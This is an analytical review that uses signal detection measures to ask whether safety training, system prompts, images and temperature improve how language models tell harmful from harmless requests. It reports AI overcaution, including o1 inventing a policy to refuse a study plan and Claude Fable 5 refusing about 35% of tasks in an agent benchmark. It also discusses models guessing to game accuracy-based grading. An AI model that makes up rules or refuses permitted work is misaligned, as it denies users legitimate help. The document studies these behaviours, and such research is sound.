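Reblitz-Richardson followed the process more closely, using checkpoints that OLMo-3's developers released from throughout its training. The directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. A probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, so the test was too easy to reveal any improvement in discrimination.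 *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and also concluded that later training reorganises moral structure but does not create it.

How fine-tuning connects a model's knowledge of what is harmful to its refusals depends on the method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three methods on three models and found that training on written reasoning about safety made all three models compute refusals in a distinct way.

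### Training the two signals together

If models recognise harm but don't always act on it, strengthening the connection should raise behavioural d'. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried to do this by training the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise and fall together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and the two directions, each taken at the position Zhao and colleagues had identified. For harmful prompts, HARC minimises

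max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which penalises either signal for falling below a margin m. For harmless prompts, it minimises

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which penalises either signal for being positive. HARC applies similar losses to the first 32 tokens of the response, because Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal often appears while a model is writing a harmful answer even if it was weak in the prompt. Two further losses train the model to refuse harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

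The researchers compared HARC with plain fine-tuning on the same data. They tested both on four kinds of disguised harmful request and the safe prompts from XSTest. In this table, d' and c are recomputed by counting every response that did not comply with a harmful request as a refusal.

| | Compliance with harmful requests | Safe prompts refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.41 | +0.53 |
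| Plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.72 | −0.15 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.14 | +0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 63.2% | 9.1% | 1.00 | +0.84 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 1.07 | −0.12 |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 3.06 | +0.42 |

Plain fine-tuning mostly moved the criterion, while HARC roughly doubled d' in Llama and tripled it in Qwen. HARC's advantage is smaller for Llama on CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, where the model refused 7.4% of harmless prompts before HARC and 8.1% after. Even with that false-alarm rate, its d' rose from 1.6 to 2.7. RepBend, a rival method that also alters activations, cut Llama's compliance with harmful requests to 7.8%, lower than HARC did, but the model then refused 87.8% of XSTest's safe prompts.

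Only the harmful requests were disguised, so HARC may have partly taught the models to recognise the disguises. Testing this would require harmless requests in the same disguises. Some of HARC's lower over-refusal could also come from its loss for preserving answers to harmless prompts, which plain fine-tuning lacked.

HARC's losses strengthen the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal, so its success doesn't prove that the original models already recognised these requests as harmful. But the method seems to need some signal to start from. Requests disguised as computer code produced almost no signal in either model, and HARC reduced compliance with them only from 35% to 29% in Llama and 42% to 34% in Qwen.

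## How far can the criterion move without any training?

HARC and the other methods described so far change a model's parameters. But changing only the input, for instance by adding a sentence to the system prompt, also changes a model's refusals. If one added sentence reduces harmful answers as much as a training run does, the reduction alone is not evidence that training taught the model to recognise harm.

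Signal detection theory tells us how large a shift in the criterion would explain a given cut. The share of harmful requests that a model answers is m = Φ(c − d'/2). If d' stays fixed and c falls by δ, then z(m) also falls by δ. A shift in the criterion alone can therefore reduce harmful answers from m₀ to m₁ if

δ = z(m₀) − z(m₁)

Cutting harmful answers from 20% to 10% requires shifting the criterion by 0.44. This also raises z(F) by 0.44, so a model that refused 5% of harmless requests would then refuse 11%.

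### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for 72 prompts in total. One of the vague refusal prompts reads "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit ones specify which requests to refuse, and the clearest also include instructions for when the model is unsure.

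The study's ten open models answered all of XSTest and 400 harmful requests from HarmBench under every system prompt. Its three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered only a small part of XSTest because of the cost. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into six categories, including compliance, refusal and clarification. Its input included only the response, so the system prompt could not influence the classification. It classified each response three times with differently worded instructions, and a panel of model judges decided the cases where the three results disagreed, about a quarter of the responses.

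The researchers calculated d' and c for each combination of model, kind of prompt and clarity level, and measured how much each factor mattered with partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS(factor) / [SS(factor) + SS(error)]

SS(factor) is the variation the factor explains, and SS(error) is the variation none of the factors explains. The table also shows the results for the ten open models alone and for all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

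| Partial η² | All 13 models | Ten open models | 13 models, same 28 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of prompt, effect on d' | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Kind of prompt, effect on c | 0.286 | 0.360 | 0.215 |
| Clarity, effect on d' | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Clarity, effect on c | 0.188 | 0.260 | 0.098 |

Both the kind of prompt and its clarity affected the criterion much more than they affected discrimination. The average c was 0.553 under prompts that prioritized answering and 0.302 under prompts that prioritized refusing, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. As prompts became clearer, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d' hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

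At a d' of 2.4, switching from the average answering prompt to the average refusing prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The model answers over a quarter fewer harmful requests, although it is no better at telling them from harmless ones.

Discrimination depended far more on the model (partial η² = 0.914) than on the prompt. Among the ten open models, which all answered the same requests, d' ranged from 0.98 to 3.02, while the average d' was 2.46 under answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts about evidence.

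These averages could hide larger effects in individual models. The analysis assumes that a prompt affects every model equally, but d' rose in some models and fell in others, so the effects would partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues' strict instruction, for example, barely changed d' in Claude Opus 4.7 but raised it in two other models.

The results for the proprietary models are weak evidence on their own, because only eight of the 28 shared requests are harmful. The ten open models show the same pattern without the proprietary ones.

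A more general limitation is that the analysis counts clarifying replies as non-refusals, so a model that responds to a harmful request by asking what the user intends is scored as a miss even though it has not yet helped. Clarifying replies made up about a third of all responses in the study, including responses to an additional benchmark on conflicting instructions. Prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%, which may be why d' was relatively low (2.28) under those prompts.

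The automatic judge is also imperfect. One person labelled 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with the judge on 68.6% of them (Cohen's κ = 0.564, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The person labelled 27 responses as safe help, meaning they offered a safe alternative to the request, and the judge gave that label to only 5 of them. But d' and c depend only on whether a response counts as a refusal, and the published breakdown implies that the person and the judge agreed on that for at least 91 of the 105. Nobody checked the labels for the open models this way.

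Prompts don't give complete control over refusals, either. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B system prompts that put increasing weight on safety, ending with the sentence in the title. Prompts that stressed safety made the model refuse more harmless requests, but none made it refuse all of them.

### Prompts that state the risk

Prompts can have much larger effects when they specify which mistake is dangerous. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium classify texts as positive or negative, as spoken or written, and as missing a "the" or not. The prompt either described one of the two answers as high-risk or did not mention risk. Each model classified at least 10,000 texts per condition, so sampling error is small.

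When GPT-5 judged whether sentences were spoken or written, its criterion (c) was −1.21 with a warning about one answer and +1.00 with a warning about the other. Switching the warning moved c by 1.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5, depending on the task, but by only 0.4 to 0.6 for Mistral and 0.2 to 0.7 for DeepSeek.

Only four of 27 comparisons between conditions showed a clear change in d', but three of those were for GPT-5, whose d' differed by up to 41%. Even a prompt that mentions only risk can therefore affect how well a model discriminates. These were ordinary classification tasks, and prompts may not shift refusals as far in a model with safety training.

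### A blank image

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to requests that never mention a picture. A prompt about safety might improve discrimination by reminding a model to look for harm, but a blank image can't. The researchers used 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench to test 17 open models that accept both text and images. They tested five of the models with step-by-step reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

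The criterion shifted clearly in 17 of the 22 settings. Models refused more in ten of them and less in seven. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.42. The table shows five settings, with a negative change in c meaning more refusals, as elsewhere. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
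| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.29 | −0.75 |

The share of harmful requests that Gemma-3-12B answered fell from 23.1% to 7.5%, but the model also refused more than three times as many harmless requests, and d' was practically the same. If only harmful requests were measured, this result would look like successful safety training.

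The image sometimes changed d' as well as the criterion. d' showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight, and rose in three. In Pixtral-12B, d' fell by more than c shifted. The increases are a warning that d' can rise by almost 0.4 even when a model receives no new information about harm.

These estimates assume equal variances, so Zhang and colleagues also compared, within each group, how many requests the model newly refused with how many it newly answered. In 14 settings the image clearly changed refusals in both groups, and each time the two groups moved in the same direction. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of responses and gave nearly identical shifts.

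An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could test this. They cannot explain why some models refuse more and others less.

The image probably affects the decision to refuse more than it affects how the model reads the request. In 19 settings, the image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so a later image can't change how they process the request itself. The criterion still shifted clearly in 14 of these settings.

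In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers also measured the average change that the image made to the activations at the last input position. When they added this change to the activations for 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. The image itself raised them to 81. Adding the same change to every request's activations resembles changing b in the simple model of harmfulness and refusal signals, which moves only the criterion. But this experiment covered only harmless requests, so it can't show whether discrimination stayed the same.

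### Temperature and factual questions

For factual questions, temperature might seem a natural way to move the criterion. Temperature T controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If the model gives token i a score sᵢ, it chooses that token with probability

p(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

In experiments on people, researchers can move the criterion by changing the rewards for each kind of response. Cacioli tested whether temperature has a similar effect on language models. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 trials. The models never abstained. To separate right answers from wrong ones, Cacioli used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence.

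Changing the temperature shifted both the criterion and discrimination. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion of the base version of Llama 3 8B moved by about 1.1, so that fewer answers would pass a fixed confidence cut-off. The area under the ROC curve also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86. This increase did not reflect greater knowledge, since accuracy fell at higher temperatures. A new temperature can change the answers that the confidence scores apply to, whereas a person offered a new reward still judges the same picture or sound.

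The rise in discrimination is uncertain. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalysed the trials with a fourth model added and found that the automatic scorer had been biased against long answers. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected labels, accuracy still fell as temperature rose in all four models. Discrimination, measured as how much a model's confidence revealed about whether its answer was right, stayed nearly constant in three models and changed substantially only in the base version of Llama 3. This measure differs from the original one, and the comparison covered only temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, so it does not directly refute the original result, but it weakens the case that temperature generally changes discrimination.

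Cacioli's first analysis also compared the base version of Llama 3 8B with the instruction-tuned one. Their criteria differed by 0.48, but they discriminated about equally well. Their discrimination is still similar on the corrected labels. A version of d' that allows for unequal variance is 1.47 for the base model and 1.35 for the tuned one. This suggests that instruction tuning mainly moved the criterion, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

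System prompts that asked for more or less caution did not cleanly move the criterion in this study either. The cautious prompt made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions, but it shifted the criterion c by at most 0.11 and reduced discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25.

### Comparing these shifts with fine-tuning

The table shows how some of these shifts would affect a hypothetical model that answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Its discrimination (d') is 2.5 and stays fixed across the shifts.

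| Shift observed without training | Fall in c | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| From an answering prompt to a refusing one, average | 0.25 | 14% | 8% |
| Blank image, average size | 0.42 | 10% | 11% |
| Strict instruction to Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.66 | 7% | 16% |
| Blank image, largest shift towards refusal | 0.76 | 5% | 19% |

A training method that cuts harmful answers from 20% to 10% therefore reduces them no more than a blank image does in some models. An ordinary change of system prompt might have had the same effect as the best WildJailbreak run described earlier, which cut unsafe responses from 11.5% to 7.9%, lowered c by 0.22 and left d' unchanged.

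Other training runs had effects well beyond this range. The refusal-only run by López-Ávila and colleagues lowered c by about 2.5, more than three times the largest shift towards refusal from a blank image, but did not improve d'. Their boundary pairs raised d' by about 1 compared with the same training without them, and in Du and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised a base model's d' by almost 3. None of the prompts or images that changed refusals in these studies raised d' by nearly as much, so these gains are much better evidence that training improved discrimination.

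The same input can move one model's criterion by almost 1 and leave another's unchanged, so the most informative comparison is between a fine-tuned model and the same model before that fine-tuning. If a system prompt gives the earlier version the same hit rate as the fine-tuned one with no more false alarms, the training has not improved discrimination on that test. This would not mean that alignment fine-tuning is unnecessary, because almost all the models in these studies had already been instruction-tuned, and a base model might respond differently to a safety prompt.

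## Do the training methods used for released models improve discrimination?

OpenAI has published three successive methods for training its released models to handle harmful requests: rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and safe-completions. In its experiments on rule-based rewards and safe-completions, OpenAI trained the same model in different ways, so any difference in the results comes from the training. Its main results for deliberative alignment compare different models, so differences in those results could more easily have other causes.

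### Rule-based rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's rankings of responses. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced the human rankings of safety-related responses with written rules. The rules combine simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and training then maximises

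R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on preferences about helpfulness. The weights wᵢ make responses that the rules rank higher earn a higher total reward.

The accuracy of the grader should affect discrimination, because a grader that mistakes good answers for bad ones teaches the model the wrong boundary. When Mu and colleagues used larger graders, grader accuracy rose from 44% to 94%, and the trained model refused fewer harmless requests while staying about as safe. The mix of training prompts mainly affects the criterion. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, safety and over-refusal rose and fell together.

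The team compared the rules with ordinary human rankings. The first model trained with the human rankings refused every harmless request in the test, while getting a perfect safety score. In the ranking data for harmless prompts, too few refusals were ranked low, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The team added more low-ranked refusals and trained the model again.

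The table shows results for a large model and for a smaller one that used about 0.5% as much computation. As before, the recomputed d' and c count safe responses to harmful requests as refusals. (For the smaller model, the paper's appendix appears to swap the two rates, so the table follows the main text.)

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
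| Large, helpfulness data only | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.15 | +0.45 |
| Large, human safety data | 99.0% | 15.6% | 3.35 | −0.67 |
| Large, rule-based rewards | 94.0% | 5.1% | 3.19 | +0.04 |
| Smaller, human safety data, before reinforcement learning | 90.9% | 11.3% | 2.55 | −0.06 |
| Smaller, human safety data, after | 99.3% | 24.7% | 3.14 | −0.89 |
| Smaller, rule-based rewards, before reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 10.0% | 2.55 | +0.01 |
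| Smaller, rule-based rewards, after | 94.5% | 6.3% | 3.13 | −0.03 |

In the large model, the three kinds of training gave nearly the same d'. The standard errors are around 0.15, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The criterion differed a great deal. Rule-based rewards put it near the midpoint, while human data made the model much more conservative.

Mu and colleagues summarise each model with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of safe responses and the share of harmless requests answered. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 94.4, and the one trained on human data scored 91.1. But for a given d', F1 is highest when the two shares are about equal, so the score also depends on how close the criterion is to the midpoint. If the model trained on human data kept its d' of 3.35 and had a c of 0, it would score about 95.

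Reinforcement learning improved the smaller model's discrimination by the same amount whether the reward came from human data or rules, but only human data also lowered the criterion. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human data raised c from −0.89 to −0.19 and left d' at about 3.1. The advantage of rule-based rewards over human rankings was therefore control of the criterion. OpenAI's later announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, similarly describes rule-based rewards as "a method to trade-off helpfulness and safety".

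Public test sets don't settle which method discriminates better. On harmful conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and harmless prompts from XSTest, the model trained on human data has a higher d' than the model trained with rules according to the paper's own grader (4.6 against 4.2), but a lower one according to Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier (3.9 against 4.1). The model trained with rules refused only about one of the 198 harmless prompts, so these values are very imprecise.

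### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering, whereas rule-based rewards use the rules only to grade responses. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The developers add the relevant rules to each prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers, and remove the rules from the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that is given the rules.

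Reasoning could improve discrimination by giving the model more evidence. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods by replacing each letter with another. The model decodes the request, finds that the user wants to avoid the police, and refuses. A model that answered immediately might miss the user's intent. The rules can also move the criterion, since they determine how much risk the model should accept.

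Reasoning can produce false alarms too. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report on OpenAI's first reasoning models, describes a check of about 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts. In 0.09% of them, the model made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would help the user cheat.

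The same card has results for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, and three o1 models. The table pairs the harder of OpenAI's two internal sets of harmful requests with XSTest's harmless prompts. The last column replaces the internal set with toxic WildChat conversations.

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | d' | c | d' with WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
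| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 7.6% | 1.99 | +0.44 | 3.03 |
| o1-preview | 93.4% | 2.4% | 3.48 | +0.24 | 3.87 |
| o1-mini | 93.2% | 5.2% | 3.12 | +0.07 | 3.34 |
| o1 | 92.0% | 6.0% | 2.96 | +0.07 | 3.61 |

All three o1 models discriminated better than GPT-4o. A lower criterion alone could not explain o1's result, because lowering GPT-4o's criterion enough to raise its safe responses from 71.3% to 92.0% would also have raised its refusals of harmless prompts to about 28%. The size of the gain is less certain, ranging from 0.3 to 0.8 with WildChat and from 1.0 to 1.5 with the internal set. If OpenAI chose the internal prompts partly because earlier models had failed on them, the comparison would favour the newer models.

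OpenAI's easier set is less useful here because both models' scores on harmful requests are too close to the ceiling for a reliable d'. GPT-4o handled 99% of these requests safely, and o1 handled 100% after rounding. Refusals of harmless requests fell only from 9% with GPT-4o to 7% with o1.

The change was clearest on requests that combine text and images. GPT-4o handled 99% of harmful ones safely but refused 52% of harmless ones. o1's rates were 96% and 4%. From GPT-4o to o1, d' rose from 2.28 to 3.50 and c from −1.19 to 0. If tested only on harmful requests, o1 would have looked slightly less safe than GPT-4o.

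Later work has tried to improve on deliberative alignment. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compares written rules with example cases, on the hypothesis that cases work better than rules when the right decision depends on context. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model and uses this attribution to make reasoning models safer when they answer. OpenAI also built its next method on deliberative alignment.

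### Safe-completions

Some requests don't contain enough information to tell a harmful purpose from a harmless one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic mixture remotely. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one worded as a technical calculation and refused the one worded more suspiciously.

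A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could send identically worded requests, and no training could help a model tell them apart from the text alone. Yuan and colleagues' method, safe-completions, is therefore based on the safety of the response instead of the user's intent. The model has to work out whether an answer would contain dangerous detail, which it can do without knowing who is asking.

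Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response then earns

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe response has an s of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Minor violations reduce the reward in proportion to their severity. A bare refusal also earns little, because h is low.

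An example with invented values shows how this reward sets the model's cut-offs. Suppose h is 1 for a full answer, 0.6 for a safe partial answer and 0.3 for a helpful refusal. If a full answer has a probability p of being seriously unsafe, its expected reward is 1 − p, so the model gets the most reward by answering in full when p is below 0.4. Giving partial answers a higher h would lower this cut-off, even if the model became no better at estimating p.

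To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One version had refusal training and the other had safe-completions, and everything else was meant to be the same. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completions but differed in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A grader model classified the prompts by intent, marked each response as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

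| Type of request | Safety, same model with safe-completions | Helpfulness of safe responses, same model | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Over 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is weak evidence of better discrimination, because the score can rise without any change in which requests the model refuses. A bare refusal gets 1 on the scale, a refusal with safety information gets 2, and one with useful alternatives can get 3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make responses more constructive in this way while preserving the refusal boundary.

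The improvement on dual-use requests is more informative. The model's answers to harmless requests became slightly more helpful, when they should have become less helpful if the model had only become more cautious. This is some evidence that the model got better at deciding what to include. It isn't conclusive, because replacing bare refusals with partial answers would raise average helpfulness and could hide a fall in the number of full answers.

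OpenAI also changed its policy on advice about wrongdoing. The old policy generally required models to refuse requests for such advice. The test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. This change affects which responses count as unsafe, so a model can score better under the new policy without discriminating better.

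Human reviewers who had not seen either policy provide a partial check. For each of 2,000 prompts, three to five reviewers compared the two versions' responses. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion version's share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower, so its remaining mistakes were also less serious.

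### Why fewer refusals need not mean a higher criterion

A model that can comply fully, answer partially or refuse has two cut-offs. It answers fully below the lower cut-off, answers partially between the two, and refuses above the higher one.

Suppose a model has a d' of 2 and a single cut-off at 1, halfway between the means of the harmless and harmful requests. Training replaces that cut-off with two, at 0.5 and 2, and leaves d' unchanged.

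| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, before | 16% | – | 84% |
| Harmful requests, after | 7% | 43% | 50% |
| Harmless requests, before | 84% | – | 16% |
| Harmless requests, after | 69% | 29% | 2% |

The criterion c has risen from 0 to +1 if only refusals count as "yes", but has fallen to −0.5 if partial answers count too. The model has become less conservative by the first measure and more conservative by the second, so its refusal rate alone isn't enough to determine how its criterion has changed.

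The usual scoring method would also make this model appear to discriminate better. If all partial answers are safe, 93% of its responses to harmful requests are safe, and it refuses only 2% of harmless ones. Those rates give a d' of 3.5, although the real value is still 2, because partial answers count as hits for harmful requests but not as false alarms for harmless ones. The model also now answers only 69% of harmless requests in full, down from 84%.

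Yuan and colleagues' results are therefore not enough to calculate d' or c. Calculating them requires the shares of full answers, partial answers and refusals, reported separately for harmless and harmful requests. The same problem could inflate the earlier values for o1 if the model gave partial answers to harmless requests and the grader counted them as compliance.

### System cards from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is more helpful on legitimate ones. It also reports that the model is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings. If a model refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones from the same test sets, its d' must have risen. But this comparison uses safe completions and helpfulness, so partial answers may account for some of the improvement,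 and neither d' nor c can be calculated from it.

OpenAI built its main harmful-request benchmark around cases that its existing models had handled badly. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because the policies, graders and test sets change. Plotting a trend from the o1 results to those for GPT-6 Astra would therefore be misleading.

One part of the training deliberately moves the criterion by teaching GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The model therefore has at least two criteria, depending on the user.

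OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no matching false-alarm rate for this result. A fall of 1.14 in c alone would be enough to explain the increase. If GPT-5.6 Sol refused 2% of harmless security requests, the same shift would raise that rate to 18%.

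Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It found that the safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt further improved the handling of harmful requests. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal and performance similar to that of its previous models, with some regressions on suicide and self-harm that changes to the system prompt largely fixed. These statements don't suggest that safety came from refusing more often, but they aren't precise enough to calculate d' or c.

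Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro instead of each model's rates. The two models' text safety results differ by only 0.10 percentage points, and Google says unjustified refusals remained low. The effect of such a difference on d' depends on the underlying rates. If the false-alarm rate is fixed, raising the hit rate from 90.0% to 90.1% increases d' by less than 0.01, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% increases d' by 0.21.

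Separate safeguards can also make a released product more conservative than the model inside it. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without such safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that keeping Fable 5's visible safeguards hard to circumvent would cause more false positives while the company improved its classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one agent benchmark, often after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. A low over-refusal rate for the model alone would not include these refusals.

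### Greater capability, longer reasoning or better safety training?

Newer models usually have better safety training and are more capable generally, and many reason for longer. Any of these differences could improve discrimination. For example, a more capable model may recognize a disguised harmful request, or recognize when an alarming word has an innocent meaning. OpenAI presents deliberative alignment as an example of using improvements in capability to improve safety.

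General knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference in discrimination between GPT-4o and the o1 models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and o1-mini 7%, yet o1-mini was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Reasoning is a plausible explanation because all three o1 models reason before they answer and GPT-4o does not. But we can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of safety training using the o1 card's results, because the models with one also had the other. A fair test would compare the same reasoning model with and without deliberative alignment, and vary how long it reasons.

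Scale also had only a modest effect in Mu and colleagues' experiments. The large model used about 200 times as much computation as the smaller one, but its d' was 0.06 higher with rule-based rewards and 0.21 higher with human data. However, the same automatic grader scored both models, and its errors could hide part of the difference.

Reinforcement learning improved discrimination more than scale did, but safety training may not account for all of the improvement. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards raised the smaller model's d' by 0.58. With helpfulness data alone, it raised d' from 2.48 to 2.74 and cut unsafe responses from 29% to 15%. Mu and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data teaches politeness, which may be correlated with safety. The increase in d' without safety data is small enough to be due to chance, but because of it, a comparison before and after reinforcement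 learning could overstate the effect of the safety rewards.

The results for safe-completions suggest that capability matters in at least one area, biological risk. On 620 prompts in that area, two models that differed only in whether they were trained with safe-completions were equally safe, and the one with safe-completions was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3 on the same prompts. Since safe-completions did not improve safety in the controlled comparison, GPT-5 Thinking's advantage probably came at least partly from its other differences from o3. Safe-completions may also work better in stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, but testing that would require training a refusal-only version of GPT-5.

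## Does honesty training teach a model what it knows, or to answer less often?

A request for help with a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it, but whether a model should answer a factual question depends on whether that model knows the answer. Measuring how well a model's abstentions discriminate between questions it can and can't answer therefore requires finding out what it would have answered when it said "I don't know".

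### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Researchers usually start by asking the model every test question before any honesty training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) call the questions it answers correctly "known" and the rest "unknown". They then ask the trained model the same questions, and it can respond to each kind in three ways.

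| | Trained model answers correctly | Trained model answers wrongly | Trained model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | Answer kept | New error | False alarm |
| Unknown question | Newly correct | Miss | Hit |

Abstaining again counts as the "yes" response, so H is the share of unknown questions on which the trained model abstains, and F is the share of known questions on which it abstains.

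An and Xu leave the "newly correct" cell empty, as if training could change only whether a model answers, not what it knows. In their experiment, Llama 3 8B answered 48.8% of the questions correctly before their training and 59.4% after it, on a test similar to the training data. At least a fifth of the questions labeled unknown had therefore become known. A model can also forget an answer during training. If it then abstains, that sensible abstention looks like a false alarm because the question is still labeled as known.

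The labels can also be wrong from the start. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a lucky guess makes an unknown question look known, and a formatting mistake makes a known question look unknown. Training on such labels teaches the model contradictory lessons about similar questions.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids stale labels by getting them from the model under test instead of an earlier version. The model may abstain at first, but if it does, a follow-up prompt makes it give its best guess. The guesses show which abstentions prevented errors and which withheld correct answers, though they might be less accurate than the answers the model would have given if it had been required to answer at first.

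### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstention. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model gets a higher score on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The research appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

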